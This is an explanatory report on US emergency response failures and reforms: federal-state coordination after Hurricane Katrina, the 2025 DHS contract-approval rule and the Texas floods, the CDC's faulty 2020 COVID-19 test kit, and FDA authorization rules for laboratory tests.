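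The dispute over troops probably did little to delay the evacuation. The White House made its offer more than a day after buses began arriving in large numbers, and Colonel Smith, the Louisiana emergency official, said federal troops arrived in force only after the Superdome was empty. The earlier confusion among FEMA, Blanco and Honoré did more harm.

In October 2006 Congress amended the Insurrection Act to cover natural disasters. Every state governor objected, and Congress repealed the amendment in January 2008. In December 2011 Congress passed a law adopting the compromise that Blanco had refused. Under that law, a single commander who answers to both the governor and the president is the usual arrangement when the Guard and active-duty troops work together.

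### Rescues and mutual aid

The Coast Guard rescued or evacuated roughly 33,500 people, more than 9,000 of them from hospitals. Federal law gives it its own authority to save people in danger, so it did not have to wait for requests. It also trains its crews to act on their own judgement when they cannot reach a commander. On Monday evening a Coast Guard plane from Florida was on its way to inspect oil rigs when its crew heard rescue helicopters on the radio and turned towards New Orleans instead.

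Acting alone could cause trouble for others. Coast Guard crews flew survivors from Mississippi without warning to Alabama hospitals that were already full, until Alabama sent its own staff to direct the flights. The federal health department took over 200 hospital beds in Alabama without telling the state, whose officials were still sending patients to them. In both cases it was reasonable for federal staff to act without a request, but they did not tell the people who would have to deal with the result.

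States helped each other through the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, an agreement to lend people and equipment in a disaster. The Select Committee reported that 48 states took part after Katrina and sent nearly 68,000 people to Louisiana and Mississippi, most of them National Guard soldiers.

The compact is also a pull system, since a state normally has to ask for help before others send it. It worked quickly because the states had already passed laws settling who pays, who is liable for accidents and whether a nurse licensed in one state may work in another. Each state had named the officials who could ask for help or promise it. FEMA and the Pentagon, by contrast, had to negotiate many of their assignments during the emergency.

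But the compact had limits. Louisiana received so much help that it could not process all the requests, and FEMA had to step in. Scott Wells, a FEMA official there, said Smith turned down some offers because he worried about the cost to the state.

### What Congress changed in 2006

The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, which Bush signed in October 2006, addressed several of these problems. It confirmed that the president may send help to save lives without a specific request, as long as federal officials keep the state informed as far as they can. It required FEMA to draft common mission assignments in advance, so that agencies would not have to work out the terms during a disaster. It also required FEMA's head to have emergency management experience, and wrote into law that a principal federal official cannot direct other officials. Congress also wanted a national preparedness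 system, but twenty years after Katrina the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that governments at every level still had trouble preparing for large disasters.

The act left FEMA inside DHS but barred the Secretary of Homeland Security from "substantially or significantly" reducing FEMA's powers or its ability to do its work. This restriction became important in 2025.

### The $100,000 rule

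On 11 June 2025 Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, required her personal approval for every DHS contract or grant above $100,000. The stated aim was to reduce waste. FEMA's existing reviews stayed in place, so her approval was an extra step.

Flash floods struck central Texas early on Friday 4 July and killed 138 people. Four FEMA officials told CNN that the agency ran into the new rule almost as soon as it began preparing search teams (Cohen and Williams, *FEMA's response to Texas flood slowed by Noem's cost controls*). FEMA would normally have moved such teams close to a disaster in case the state needed them. Noem gave her approval more than 72 hours after the flooding began, according to KSAT (2025), a Texas television station drawing on CNN's reporting. The teams arrived on Tuesday evening and started work on Wednesday.

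Whistleblowers later gave the department's internal list of requests to the Democratic minority staff of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. According to the list, Noem approved the search teams on Monday 7 July, which fits CNN's account. It also showed that a contract for staff to answer survivors' calls had been sent to the department on 3 July, the day before the floods, and that she approved it on 10 July. The minority staff cited press reports that FEMA answered only about 15,000 of 55,000 calls between 6 and 10 July.

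The administration rejected the criticism and called its response fast and robust (Fortune, 2025). DHS said every call had received an urgent response, and a spokeswoman said Noem reviewed all contracts within 24 hours. But Noem's memo allowed at least five days for a review.

David Richardson, FEMA's acting head during the floods, said in ABC News' *Former FEMA administrator speaks out about Kristi Noem's downfall, deadly Texas flooding* (2026) that Texas got what it needed, and denied that FEMA had held back essential help. He also said that he eventually "overrode DHS headquarters and sent the support anyhow". This supports the critics' main point, because even though he defended the response, he thought he had to break the rule to help Texas properly.

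Richardson thought the rule was well intentioned but unworkable in a large disaster, when FEMA might have to write contracts worth at least $500 million a day. Even if the average contract were worth $5 million, the Secretary would have to approve 100 a day.

The harm caused by the delay is harder to determine. Most of the victims probably died within hours, before any federal team could have reached them, and Texas had its own rescue teams. The delay more likely slowed the search for the missing and the first payments to survivors.

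The rule affected far more than Texas. The minority staff counted 1,062 requests on the list, which ran to 8 September 2025, and found that Noem had approved about 13 percent of them, after an average of three weeks. Democrats had a political interest in making the rule look bad, but this average may well understate the delay because it leaves out requests still waiting. Officials also found ways around the rule. The minority staff cited reports of a sharp rise in DHS contracts worth $99,999.

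An exemption for urgent work in a declared disaster would have kept most of the rule's protection against waste.

### FEMA in late 2026

President Trump fired Noem in March 2026. Her successor, Markwayne Mullin, ended the rule on 1 April, when about $2.2 billion of recovery and preparedness money was waiting for approval, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DHS boss rescinds restrictive $100,000 approval process, giving hope to FEMA relief* (2026). States did not get all the money at once, because a government shutdown had left DHS without new funding and FEMA's disaster fund was running low.

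The minority staff had argued that the rule violated the 2006 act. In September a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that DHS had "unlawfully ordered" FEMA to cut its workforce by half (Heckman, 2026, *DHS secretary defends smaller FEMA workforce after judge challenges 50% staffing cut*). Mullin argued that new technology would let FEMA work with fewer people.

FEMA had 20,300 employees in June 2026, 22 percent fewer than in January 2025, according to *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress* (Frank, 2026). In August the Senate confirmed Cameron Hamilton as its administrator, the first permanent one of Trump's second term. Hamilton had been acting head until May 2025, when he lost the job after saying FEMA should not be abolished.

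FEMA now looks unlikely to be abolished, but the states will probably have to do more. According to Miller (2026), *FEMA chief tells states to prepare to go it alone on disasters*, Hamilton told state officials on 20 October to build up enough money and capacity to handle most disasters without federal help. He said the administration planned "national mutual aid" between states and that changes could begin within six months. The Congressional Research Service noted that a bill before Congress and proposals from a Trump-appointed council would also give the states a larger role.

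There is a reasonable case for this. Fugate, who later ran FEMA under President Obama, said in States Newsroom's *FEMA is off the chopping block* (2026) that both parties had long discussed moving costs back to the states. He had seen the current administration refuse help only after smaller disasters, not after a catastrophe. If states handled the smaller ones, FEMA could concentrate on the disasters that overwhelm them.

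But states need time and money to prepare. Tennessee's governor asked for $100 million for a state disaster fund, and lawmakers approved $44.2 million. Mutual aid also works only if the stricken state can work out what it needs and ask for it, which parts of Louisiana could not do in 2005. For a disaster on that scale, FEMA would still need enough trained staff to send help before the state asks.

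## COVID-19: the failed CDC test kit

In early 2020, the CDC shipped the country's first COVID-19 test kits before it had finished checking them. This was nearly the opposite of the mistake made after Katrina, when much federal help came late because officials waited for requests and approvals. The kits began reaching public health laboratories on 7 February. Two weeks later, 36 of the 93 laboratories that received them had reported a fault in one component, 6 had reported a fault in another, and only 7 had said their kits worked, according to the majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022).

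### How the test works

The test checks a patient's swab for the virus's genetic material. A swab usually holds too little of it to detect directly, so the laboratory copies it using the polymerase chain reaction (PCR). The coronavirus stores its genes as RNA, which an enzyme first converts into DNA. A machine then heats and cools the sample repeatedly. Each cycle can double the number of copies, so thirty cycles can turn one copy into about a billion.

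Short pieces of synthetic DNA ensure that the machine copies only the right stretch of the virus's genes. Two, called primers, stick to the ends of the stretch and mark where copying starts. A third, the probe, sticks between them and carries a dye that cannot glow while the probe is whole. When the copying enzyme reaches the probe, it cuts the probe and frees the dye to glow. If the sample glows brightly enough within 40 cycles, the result is positive.

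The CDC's kit looked for three stretches of one viral gene, N1, N2 and N3, each with its own primers and probe. In *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus*, the agency's study of the failure, Lee, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) explained that N1 and N2 matched only the new virus. N3 matched a stretch that related coronaviruses share, so that the test might still work if the virus mutated elsewhere. If only one or two of the three gave a signal, the result was inconclusive and the laboratory had to repeat the test.

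Before using the kit on patients, each laboratory had to try it on two kinds of control. The positive control contains synthetic viral material and should always give a signal. The negative control, usually plain water, should never give one. If the water tests positive, a patient's positive result no longer shows that the patient has the virus, so the laboratory cannot use the kit. PCR is so sensitive that a trace of stray viral material can make the water test positive.

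These checks protected patients. *Summary of the Findings* (2020), by the Office of the General Counsel at HHS, the CDC's parent department, reported no evidence that the fault had given any patient a wrong result.

### A research laboratory becomes a factory

On 7 January 2020 the head of the CDC's center for respiratory diseases asked a scientist in its Respiratory Virus Diagnostic Laboratory to plan a test. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that this laboratory normally had two or three scientists and a budget of $200,000 to $300,000 a year. It researched respiratory viruses other than influenza and was not set up to manufacture anything.

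The scientist, Stephen Lindstrom, had worked in the CDC's influenza laboratory, where he helped create the test for the 2009 swine flu pandemic. According to NPR's *CDC Report*, those kits went out quickly and worked.

On 15 January Lindstrom presented his plan and asked for about 20 more people, including specialists in manufacturing and quality control. He got about 13, some of them part-time. Colleagues recalled him phoning other parts of the CDC to plead for help, but some managers wanted to keep their teams together. So Lindstrom ran the project and took part in every stage of it, which left nobody independent to check the work.

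Lindstrom had no written procedure of his own for making a kit, and neither of the CDC's two emergency plans covered the subject, so he started from the influenza laboratory's procedures. Many of their steps applied only to influenza or to that laboratory, and he had to write new ones as he worked. His earlier success with the swine flu kit, in a laboratory with established procedures and far more money and staff, suggests how much these conditions mattered. The comparison is imperfect because the CDC knew much more about influenza than about the new virus.

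The small team was good at the science. By 18 January it had a working test for use inside the CDC, and within days it had confirmed the first US case. Making a kit for others was harder, because the CDC had to produce the ingredients in bulk, dry them, pack them and ship them to laboratories that had never used the test.

The CDC had no backup kit. The World Health Organization published instructions for a German test on 16 January, but CDC scientists thought they could make a better one, according to notes of the HHS lawyers' interviews that BuzzFeed News obtained. CDC officials later said that switching would have saved little time, because the German test had not begun the US authorization process.

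### Making the virus next to the test

Three CDC laboratories worked on the kit. The Biotechnology Core Facility, known as the Core Lab, made the primers and probes. Lindstrom's laboratory mixed and checked them, and a third laboratory dried and packed them.

China had published the virus's genetic sequence, but the CDC had no sample of the virus. Lindstrom's team therefore needed synthetic viral material to check whether the test worked. Outside suppliers told the team that providing it would take at least two weeks, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. HHS lawyers said the wait was up to 10 days.

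The team turned instead to the Core Lab, which was already making the primers and probes. Its staff would not usually make viral material in the same laboratory at the same time as these, because a trace of it could ruin the test. They first declined, then agreed because of the urgency. They used separate machines in separate rooms and delivered the material on 14 January.

The CDC had taken this risk before. In 2012 it made both parts of its test for MERS, a disease caused by a related virus, in one place, and the first version was contaminated, BuzzFeed News reported.

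Even so, the decision was defensible in mid-January. Waiting would certainly have taken time, perhaps two weeks, and contamination was only a possibility. But the risk was worth taking only if someone was going to check the finished kits properly before they shipped.

### Four versions of one check

The team kept its records in two incompatible document systems, and staff could not tell current procedures from drafts and obsolete ones. The HHS Office of Inspector General found about four versions of the quality-control procedure. The team used one on a small trial batch, put another in its FDA application, gave a third to the CDC office that approves tests for use on patients, and sent a fourth to the public health laboratories as instructions.

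Lindstrom told the Senate investigators that his laboratory used only one document system and that better record-keeping would not have prevented the contamination. He may be right about the second point, but consistent procedures would have given the team a better chance of noticing the fault.

On 1 February the packing laboratory assembled the kits and learned that they would be sent to the distribution warehouse the next day, before the final check. The team followed the wrong procedure in the first round of that check. When it used the right one on 6 February, one kit in three failed, and shipments to the states began the same day.

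Officials told NPR that there was still time to stop the kits. According to Lindstrom's own timeline, his team saw one false signal in N3 that day and could not reproduce it in five more attempts, so he approved the kits. The CDC had set no limit on how many failures were acceptable, which left the decision to him. Some quality-assurance staff later told the HHS lawyers that they had raised concerns, but Lindstrom's laboratory had treated the odd results as "anomalies".

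Lindstrom disputes the one-in-three figure and puts the rate of false signals at 2.78 percent for N1 and 5.56 percent for N3. Both accounts could be roughly right, because a kit fails if any of its negative controls gives a signal. Suppose each water sample has a 5.56 percent chance of a false N3 signal and a laboratory runs seven of them. The chance of at least one false signal is then:

1 − (1 − 0.0556)⁷ = about 33 percent.

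In the CDC Advisory Committee to the Director's *Review of the Shortcomings of CDC's First COVID-19 Test* (2023), outside experts thought even Lindstrom's rates were far too high for a successful test.

A recall on 6 February would have saved little time by itself, since public health laboratories began reporting the fault on 8 February. The CDC would have gained more by using the right procedure in late January, before it packed the kits.

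### A task force that passed on updates

For the first two weeks, the center for respiratory diseases led the CDC's response. Its managers asked Lindstrom's team when the test would be ready, but nobody supervised how the team was making it. Lindstrom's plan had no milestones for the managers to check, and his usual supervisor had only an administrative role. The center's leaders told the HHS Office of Inspector General that, because most of them were not scientists, they trusted the team.

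On 21 January the CDC moved to an agency-wide response, which might have brought closer supervision. It set up a laboratory task force, but the task force's first leader said the group took no part in scientific decisions and only relayed progress reports between the laboratory and senior officials. The CDC told the auditors that it was not used to emergencies in which the main need was a new test.

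The CDC Advisory Committee to the Director found that the three laboratories were never under a single leader. Lindstrom's laboratory belonged to one CDC center and the other two belonged to another, and the emergency structure did not include the Core Lab. The official in charge of laboratory work said she had no power to oversee the test's development. She and others in the laboratory response said they did not hear about the failed final check for months. Lindstrom also reportedly bypassed the emergency structure to speak directly to senior leaders.

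So the larger response put more people above the laboratory but made none of them responsible for whether the kit worked. They also added to the pressure on staff, who told the auditors that constant requests for updates had been a burden.

### What was wrong with the kits

Timothy Stenzel, who ran the FDA office that oversees diagnostic tests, flew to Atlanta on Saturday 22 February to find the fault in the test kit. Security guards would not let him in because it was the weekend, BuzzFeed News reported, and he began his tour on Sunday. No single person could explain to him how the CDC had made the kit from start to finish. He found that Lindstrom's laboratory also handled patients' samples, some of them positive, and called it "molecularly dirty". CDC staff disputed his description. One former official told NPR that he had only seen empty, washed beakers on a counter.

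Later inquiries reached different conclusions about the two faulty components.

| Inquiry | N1 | N3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stenzel's visit, February 2020 | Contamination, probably in Lindstrom's laboratory | The same |
| HHS Office of the General Counsel, June 2020 | Not identified as faulty | Contamination, probably in Lindstrom's laboratory |
| Lee and colleagues, December 2021 | Contamination, probably in Lindstrom's laboratory | Design flaw |
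| CDC Advisory Committee to the Director, February 2023 | Contamination, in a laboratory it did not try to identify | Design flaw more likely |
| HHS Office of Inspector General, October 2023 | Could not rule out contamination | Cited the CDC's finding of a possible design flaw |

The inquiries only partly agree about contamination. In their summary, the lawyers blamed contamination for the fault in N3, but the CDC's scientists found evidence of it only in N1. In a second report in January 2021, which HHS did not publish, the lawyers accepted that a design flaw could have contributed and said they could not rule out any of the three laboratories.

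The evidence that N1 was contaminated is strong. Lee and colleagues sequenced the DNA from water samples that had tested positive and found a stretch of viral code with four small differences from the real virus. Those differences matched synthetic material that the CDC had made at about the same time as the kits.

It is much less clear where the contamination happened. The Core Lab made the synthetic material and Lindstrom's laboratory used it, so either could have contaminated the kits. Lee and colleagues argued that the material got in after manufacture, because an earlier batch of N1 was clean. But that batch probably came from reagents the Core Lab made around 10 to 13 January, before it made any viral material. The Core Lab made the reagents for the kits around 23 to 27 January, so the clean batch does not rule out contamination during manufacture.

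Both sides also had an interest in the answer. Most of the paper's authors worked in the division that includes the Core Lab, and one was the Core Lab's chief. Lindstrom blames the Core Lab, partly because his team found traces of contamination in N1 material that had not previously left the Core Lab. But his team ran that test in its own laboratory, the other possible source of the contamination. Geoffrey Baird, a laboratory medicine expert, said in BuzzFeed News' *The CDC Blames Contamination And Design Flaws* that chemical analysis probably cannot settle the question.

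For N3, Lee and colleagues found no contaminating DNA, but they found that the probe and one of the primers could stick to each other, which let the enzyme copy them and release the dye with no virus present. This happened with N3 from three sources, including a commercial supplier. Lindstrom replied that companies kept selling N3, and that a senior employee at one had run the test for a month and seen "zero inconsistencies".

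The design flaw is still the better explanation, but it does not account for how much the rate of false signals varied by source. They appeared in 97 percent of water samples tested with N3 from the original kits, but in at most 2 percent of those tested with N3 from the other two sources. Lee and colleagues suggested that the fault got worse as the kits aged, but said they did not know why the rate varied so much. Age alone cannot explain why so many laboratories saw the fault in February, when the kits were less than two weeks old.

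If the CDC's scientists are right about N3, the decision to make viral material in the Core Lab mattered less than it seems. Six times as many laboratories reported trouble with N3 as with N1. Waiting for an outside supplier might have kept N1 clean, but most of the laboratories that reported trouble would still have received a kit they could not use as designed.

### Too little review

It took 52 days to get from the first assignment to a working kit:

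30 days (7 January to the first shipment) + 22 (to the replacement kit on 28 February) = 52 days.

This was almost entirely a delivery delay. The CDC had recognised the threat and ordered a test, but could not produce one that worked.

Outside review of the kit was quick and limited, so excessive review does not explain the failure. The FDA authorised the kit on 4 February, one day after the CDC applied. FDA reviewers looked at results from the test the CDC used internally, which had shown no problem, but did not check the batch going to the states. Federal rules on laboratory quality covered testing patients but not making kits, so no outside regulator inspected the manufacturing either.

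Of the checks the CDC missed, a design review would probably have been the easiest. The advisory committee noted that the kind of software test designers commonly use could have predicted the trouble with N3. The CDC had no record that laboratory experts had formally reviewed and approved the design. Such a review would have taken far less than the three weeks the agency lost.

Ordinary bureaucracy did slow the repair a little. Lindstrom said he submitted orders to two outside manufacturers on 15 February, but the CDC did not place them until 20 and 21 February. The agency eventually got the kits working by dropping N3.

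### Reforms and staff cuts

In August 2023 the CDC said it had dealt with four of the auditors' six recommendations and was working on the other two. Since 2022 a review board has examined new infectious disease tests before the CDC shares them, with input from at least three CDC laboratory scientists who did not develop the test. The board can work faster in an emergency. New guidelines set out who is in charge of laboratory work as a response grows. The agency also planned a reserve of trained staff, a new center to support its laboratories, and one electronic system for managing documents and quality.

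The CDC began some of these practices earlier, when it developed a combined test for influenza and COVID-19. It asked outside experts to comment on the design and had three public health laboratories try the test first.

The advisory committee also recommended that outside experts help review new tests and that several laboratories, some of them private, develop tests at the same time. These measures would guard against a failure at the CDC, which can happen even if the agency improves its own procedures.

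The reforms also depend on funding and staff. The CDC's laboratory chief told KFF Health News in 2023 that one-time funding would not be enough. In February 2025 the agency was losing most of the scientists in a fellowship programme it had created after earlier safety failures, according to Newsday (2025). It closed its hepatitis laboratory that April. In June, ContagionLive (2025) cited a report that the agency was rehiring the laboratory's staff. By October about 3,000 people had left the CDC and 1,300 more were on paid leave, according to union figures in Scientific American's *CDC Cuts Threaten Public Health Nationwide, Fired Employees Say* (2025).

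On 1 April 2026 the CDC paused its testing for rabies, mpox and more than two dozen other diseases. AJMC (2026) reported that HHS called this a routine quality review and expected testing to resume within weeks. Scott Becker, head of the Association of Public Health Laboratories, said in CIDRAP News' *State public health labs step up as CDC pauses testing* that the pause was unrelated to the cuts and that such reviews had been going on since 2024. But in HealthDay's *Some CDC Lab Testing Paused Amid Internal Review* (2026) he said that the CDC was pausing more tests than ever, and that staff losses might be a reason. The agency had lost 20 to 25 percent of its staff in a year, and its rabies and poxvirus laboratories about half of theirs.

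Both explanations could be true. An agency that stops using tests while it reviews them is doing what the CDC failed to do in February 2020, but a laboratory with half its staff will take longer to finish the review. The cuts probably threaten the plan for reserve staff more than they threaten the written procedures. Even in 2020, when the CDC's laboratories had more people to lend, Lindstrom could not get the 20 he asked for.

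## COVID-19: why other laboratories could not test sooner

The failure of the CDC's kit would have mattered less if another test had been available. Hospital, university and commercial laboratories had the staff and machines for PCR, and many routinely designed their own tests. But until 29 February 2020, no American laboratory could offer patients a COVID-19 test other than the CDC's. The FDA required laboratories to get its permission before using their own tests, and few could find the virus samples they needed to apply.

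### A shortcut for some, a hurdle for others

A company that wants to sell a medical test normally has to give the FDA "reasonable assurance" that it is safe and effective. Since 2004 the FDA has also been able to issue an emergency use authorization (EUA), which requires less evidence. The health secretary first has to declare that an emergency justifies it, as he did for COVID-19 tests on 4 February 2020. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022) lists the four legal criteria that a product must then meet:

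- The disease is serious or life-threatening, and the agent named in the declaration causes it.
- It is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective in preventing, diagnosing or treating the disease.
- It is reasonable to believe that the product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.
- There is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

"May be effective" is a much easier standard to meet. *Covid-19 Molecular Diagnostic Testing* (Shuren and Stenzel, 2020) puts a laboratory's application for full approval at about 1,000 pages and one for an EUA at about 40. Jeffrey Shuren ran the FDA's medical devices center, and Timothy Stenzel was the FDA official who had gone to Atlanta to inspect the CDC's laboratories.

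For hospital laboratories, though, an EUA was an extra step. A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs and uses. The FDA has claimed the power to regulate these tests since 1992, but for decades it mostly chose not to. A different agency, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, oversees the laboratories under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). CLIA requires them to employ qualified staff and to check that a new test is accurate before they use it on patients.

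Without an emergency, a certified hospital laboratory could have built a test for a new virus and started using it without asking the FDA. After the emergency declaration, it needed an emergency use authorization (EUA). *Early Development and Regulation of Diagnostic Testing for COVID-19* (Sarata, 2021) explains that an EUA shortens review for a company selling kits but adds a review for a laboratory using its own test. The FDA required this because a false negative for an infectious disease endangers other people as well as the patient.

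Some laboratories misunderstood the process and did not know they could apply for permission, but they were right to think that the FDA wanted them to have it. The agency confirmed this in late February, when it refused to let public health laboratories use their own tests without an EUA. By contrast, Gibbs and Javitt, lawyers whose clients include laboratories and test makers, write in *A Test of the Emergency (Use Authorization) System* that the FDA let laboratories use their own tests freely in the swine flu pandemic of 2009.

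### What the FDA knew in February

| Date in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 February | The CDC completes its application for an EUA |
| 4 February | The health secretary makes the declaration, and the FDA authorises the CDC's test |
| 10 February | The CDC tells the FDA that 10 public health laboratories have reported problems with N3, one of the kit's components |
| 12 February | The CDC raises the number to 26 |
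| 21 February | The FDA asks the CDC how widely public health laboratories are using the test, and learns that only seven are |
| 24 February | The Association of Public Health Laboratories asks the FDA to let some of its members use their own tests at once |
| 26 February | The FDA lets laboratories run the CDC's test without N3 |
| By 27 February | The FDA refuses the association's request |
| 29 February | The FDA authorises New York State's own test and lets qualified laboratories start testing before it reviews their applications |

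The FDA heard about the faults quickly but took much longer to learn how little testing was happening. It deals with the developer of an authorised test, here the CDC, and not with the laboratories that use it. Its staff assumed that dozens of public health laboratories were running the CDC's test and could meet the country's needs until other tests arrived. News reports made them doubt this. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that the CDC's answer on 21 February "surprised FDA". The CDC added that the seven laboratories and its own in Atlanta were meeting the nation's needs.

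The FDA learned the full effect of the fault 13 days after laboratories began reporting it to the CDC on 8 February, and took another eight days to change the rules. The first delay would have been easy to shorten. The laboratories' association held regular calls with the CDC, but the FDA joined those calls only after receiving the letter of 24 February. If the FDA had called the association on 12 February, when it already knew of trouble at 26 laboratories, it would probably have learned most of what it needed to know.

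The FDA did work hard to repair the CDC's kit. The cause of the fault mattered legally, because the CDC could correct a manufacturing problem under its existing emergency use authorization but would need a new one to correct a faulty design. Stenzel blamed contamination, a manufacturing problem, so the CDC did not have to apply again.

Under the policy of 29 February, a laboratory certified for the most complex kinds of testing could begin as soon as it had checked its test and notified the FDA. It then had 15 business days to apply for an EUA. Seven laboratories gave notice within a week, 65 had done so by late March, and 245 by 11 May. The earlier rule seems to have been holding laboratories back, but the slow start suggests that it was not the only obstacle.

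### No virus to test against

To show that a test works, a laboratory has to try it on samples known to contain the virus. When a new outbreak begins abroad, a country may have almost no such samples. Even the CDC had no patient sample until it found the first US case. In mid-February the FDA learned that other developers were struggling to get samples. Some material became available later that month, but only to certain developers, such as those qualified to handle live virus. Most developers had to wait until mid- or late March. Of 226 developers who told the HHS Office of Inspector General that they had tried to get material to validate their tests, 173 said that getting it was at least somewhat challenging.

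On 29 February the FDA lowered its demands, requiring fewer patient samples and allowing more "contrived" ones, which laboratories make by adding viral material to human specimens. Contrived samples are easier to get but less reliable. The FDA eventually authorised 59 tests on this basis, then began asking for patient samples again in May. The change in May was sensible, but some developers who had applied under the old instructions had to repeat their experiments.

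The shortage is important to the FDA's defence. FDA officials said that no developer except the CDC sent them a set of clinical validation data until the end of February, according to GAO's *FDA Took Steps to Help Make Tests Available* (2022). If so, the agency had no backlog of finished applications before then.

But laboratories that expect a difficult process may never apply. Shuren and Stenzel acknowledged that some laboratories said they might not develop a test because they thought the validation was too burdensome. One developer told the inspector general's survey that before 29 February the obstacles were "so high that we could not apply". Some of the burden was clerical, as the FDA required applicants to send everything on paper until some time in February.

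Dropping the EUA requirement on 4 February might have let the best-equipped laboratories, which could handle live virus or make a good substitute, start testing a week or two earlier. Many others would have faced much the same delay, because CLIA would still have required laboratories to check their tests and these lacked the virus samples to do so.

### Who qualified for a test

The CDC also decided who should be tested. For most of February, its criteria generally limited testing to people with symptoms who had recently been in China or in close contact with a confirmed patient. This was a reasonable way to use a scarce test if travellers were bringing in all the cases, but testing only these people could not show whether they were. Someone who caught the virus from an undiagnosed neighbour did not qualify, so the case went uncounted, and the official figures continued to make it look as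 if the virus was not spreading inside the country.

On 19 February a hospital in Sacramento, California, admitted a seriously ill woman who had not travelled and had no known contact with a patient. The hospital said its doctors asked for a test when she arrived but could not get one immediately because she did not fit the CDC's testing criteria. The CDC said it first heard of her on 23 February. Her positive result came back on 26 February, making her the first known US patient with no link to travel or another case. Within two days the CDC widened its criteria to include people with severe unexplained illness, and in early March it left the decision largely to doctors.

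The CDC's testing criteria help to explain its assurance to the FDA on 21 February. The CDC was comparing its capacity with a demand that those criteria kept low, and seven laboratories plus its own in Atlanta may well have been enough for the few people who qualified.

### The Seattle Flu Study

The Seattle Flu Study was already collecting nasal swabs from people with respiratory symptoms around the city, and these could show whether the new virus was spreading. In January its laboratory prepared to test them for the virus. The law professors Evans and Clayton (2020) write in *Deadly Delay* that the researchers "were ordered to stop" on 16 February because they lacked FDA approval.

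The New York Times report that they cite, by Sheri Fink and Mike Baker, gives a different sequence. On 16 February a CDC official e-mailed the researchers that they would have to check with the FDA before using their test for screening. The researchers waited until 25 February, then began testing without approval. They soon found the virus in a local teenager who had not travelled, and told health officials. Federal officials told them to stop only after this. A day later the officials partly relented. They allowed tests on new swabs if participants signed a new consent form, but not on the thousands of swabs already collected. On 9 March state regulators halted the work again because the laboratory was not certified under CLIA.

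The FDA's rule was only one of the obstacles. The participants had agreed to research on flu, and the laboratory was not certified to give patients results. Each rule protected people from a real harm, such as a careless diagnosis or the use of their samples without consent. But the researchers had to satisfy several authorities, none of which could waive all the rules.

CLIA does not cover research laboratories whose results are not used in patient care, so the researchers might have been able to test the swabs anonymously and report only that the virus was spreading. But they would then have known that some participants were infected and been unable to tell them.

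In May 2020, the FDA intervened in Seattle again, telling a separate project, the Seattle Coronavirus Assessment Network, to stop testing swabs that people took at home until it had an EUA. The project had the state health department's approval, and had run about 8,500 tests and found dozens of undiagnosed cases. Gibbs and Javitt note that it had applied for an EUA several weeks earlier. The FDA was worried about the risks of collecting samples at home.

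### Did the FDA have the authority?

Evans and Clayton argue that the FDA had no power to require EUAs for laboratory-developed tests. The emergency law applies to drugs, devices and biological products. A kit that one laboratory ships to others is a device, so the FDA was right to make the CDC apply for an EUA. But in their view a test that a laboratory designs and runs itself is part of a professional service, which Congress chose to regulate through CLIA.

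They concede that the equipment and chemicals in such a test technically fit the legal definition of a device, but think that reading the definition so broadly would lead to absurd results. For example, a doctor might make a pair of reading glasses to use when writing prescriptions, and nobody would expect the FDA to approve them.

Evans and Clayton also say that the FDA's review added little, because it required much the same accuracy checks as CLIA. The main difference was that inspectors look at a laboratory's data every two years under CLIA, while the FDA wanted to see it within about three weeks. This difference seems more important than they allow, because a laboratory could use a faulty test through the whole first wave of a pandemic before an inspector looked at the data.

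Another weakness is that they concentrate on the policies the FDA published from 29 February onwards, which made testing easier, rather than on the older requirement that held laboratories back earlier in the month. Evans and Clayton say that the FDA's 2017 guidance on emergency powers did not claim authority over laboratory services, but Sarata cites it as support for the requirement. Specialists disagree about what the guidance meant, so a hospital laboratory could hardly have been sure during an outbreak.

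Gibbs and Javitt point out that even if the FDA had the authority, it could have chosen not to enforce the requirement, as it did in 2009. It did so on 29 February, at least until laboratories had time to apply, although the law had not changed since 4 February.

Shuren and Stenzel defend the requirement on practical grounds and do not answer the legal argument. They write that the new policy put laboratories "on the honor system". When the FDA examined 125 applications from laboratories, it found problems with the design or validation of 82 tests. Of the first seven laboratories to use the policy, one withdrew its test because of contamination, and three others had tests with design or validation problems.

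Gibbs and Javitt note that a "problem" in those figures can be missing paperwork, so the figures do not show that two-thirds of the tests gave wrong answers. The FDA helped most of the laboratories correct their problems and continue testing. But some of the problems were serious, and the FDA refused several of the tests.

Shuren and Stenzel also use an example to show how much damage even a good test can do. Suppose a test detects 98 percent of infected people and correctly clears 99 percent of uninfected people. If 5 million people take it in a day and 1 percent of them are infected, the results are:

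- infected people: 50,000, of whom the test finds 49,000 and misses 1,000;
- uninfected people: 4,950,000, of whom 49,500 wrongly test positive.

About half of the positive results are therefore wrong. The example is less relevant to February 2020, when doctors mainly wanted to test people who were already ill. If one in five of those tested had been infected, about 96 percent of the positive results would have been right. Without a test, doctors had to guess who was infected. The danger of false results was a good reason to check laboratories' data soon after they started testing, but a weaker reason to stop certified laboratories from starting.

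### A rule made and struck down

The government then changed its position several times. In August 2020 HHS announced that the FDA could not require review of any laboratory-developed test, even in the pandemic, without first completing formal rulemaking. Pew Charitable Trusts' *COVID-19 Tests Highlight Need for Strengthened FDA Oversight and Diagnostics Legislation* (2021) warned that the policy could lead to inaccurate tests. It supported the VALID Act, a bipartisan bill that would have put all diagnostic tests under one system of FDA oversight.

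Some laboratories still wanted EUAs, partly because an EUA brought legal protection if something went wrong. But in October the FDA stopped reviewing their applications for COVID-19 tests, and in November HHS ordered it to resume. A year later, under a new president, HHS withdrew the August 2020 policy. Congress did not pass the VALID Act.

In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule declaring that laboratory-developed tests were medical devices. The rule would have ended, over four years, the agency's practice of mostly not regulating them. Laboratory groups sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down. His main reason, similar to Evans and Clayton's, was that the law on devices covers products, while a laboratory's own test is a professional service that Congress put under CLIA. The government did not appeal, and in September 2025 the FDA restored the old wording of its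 regulations.

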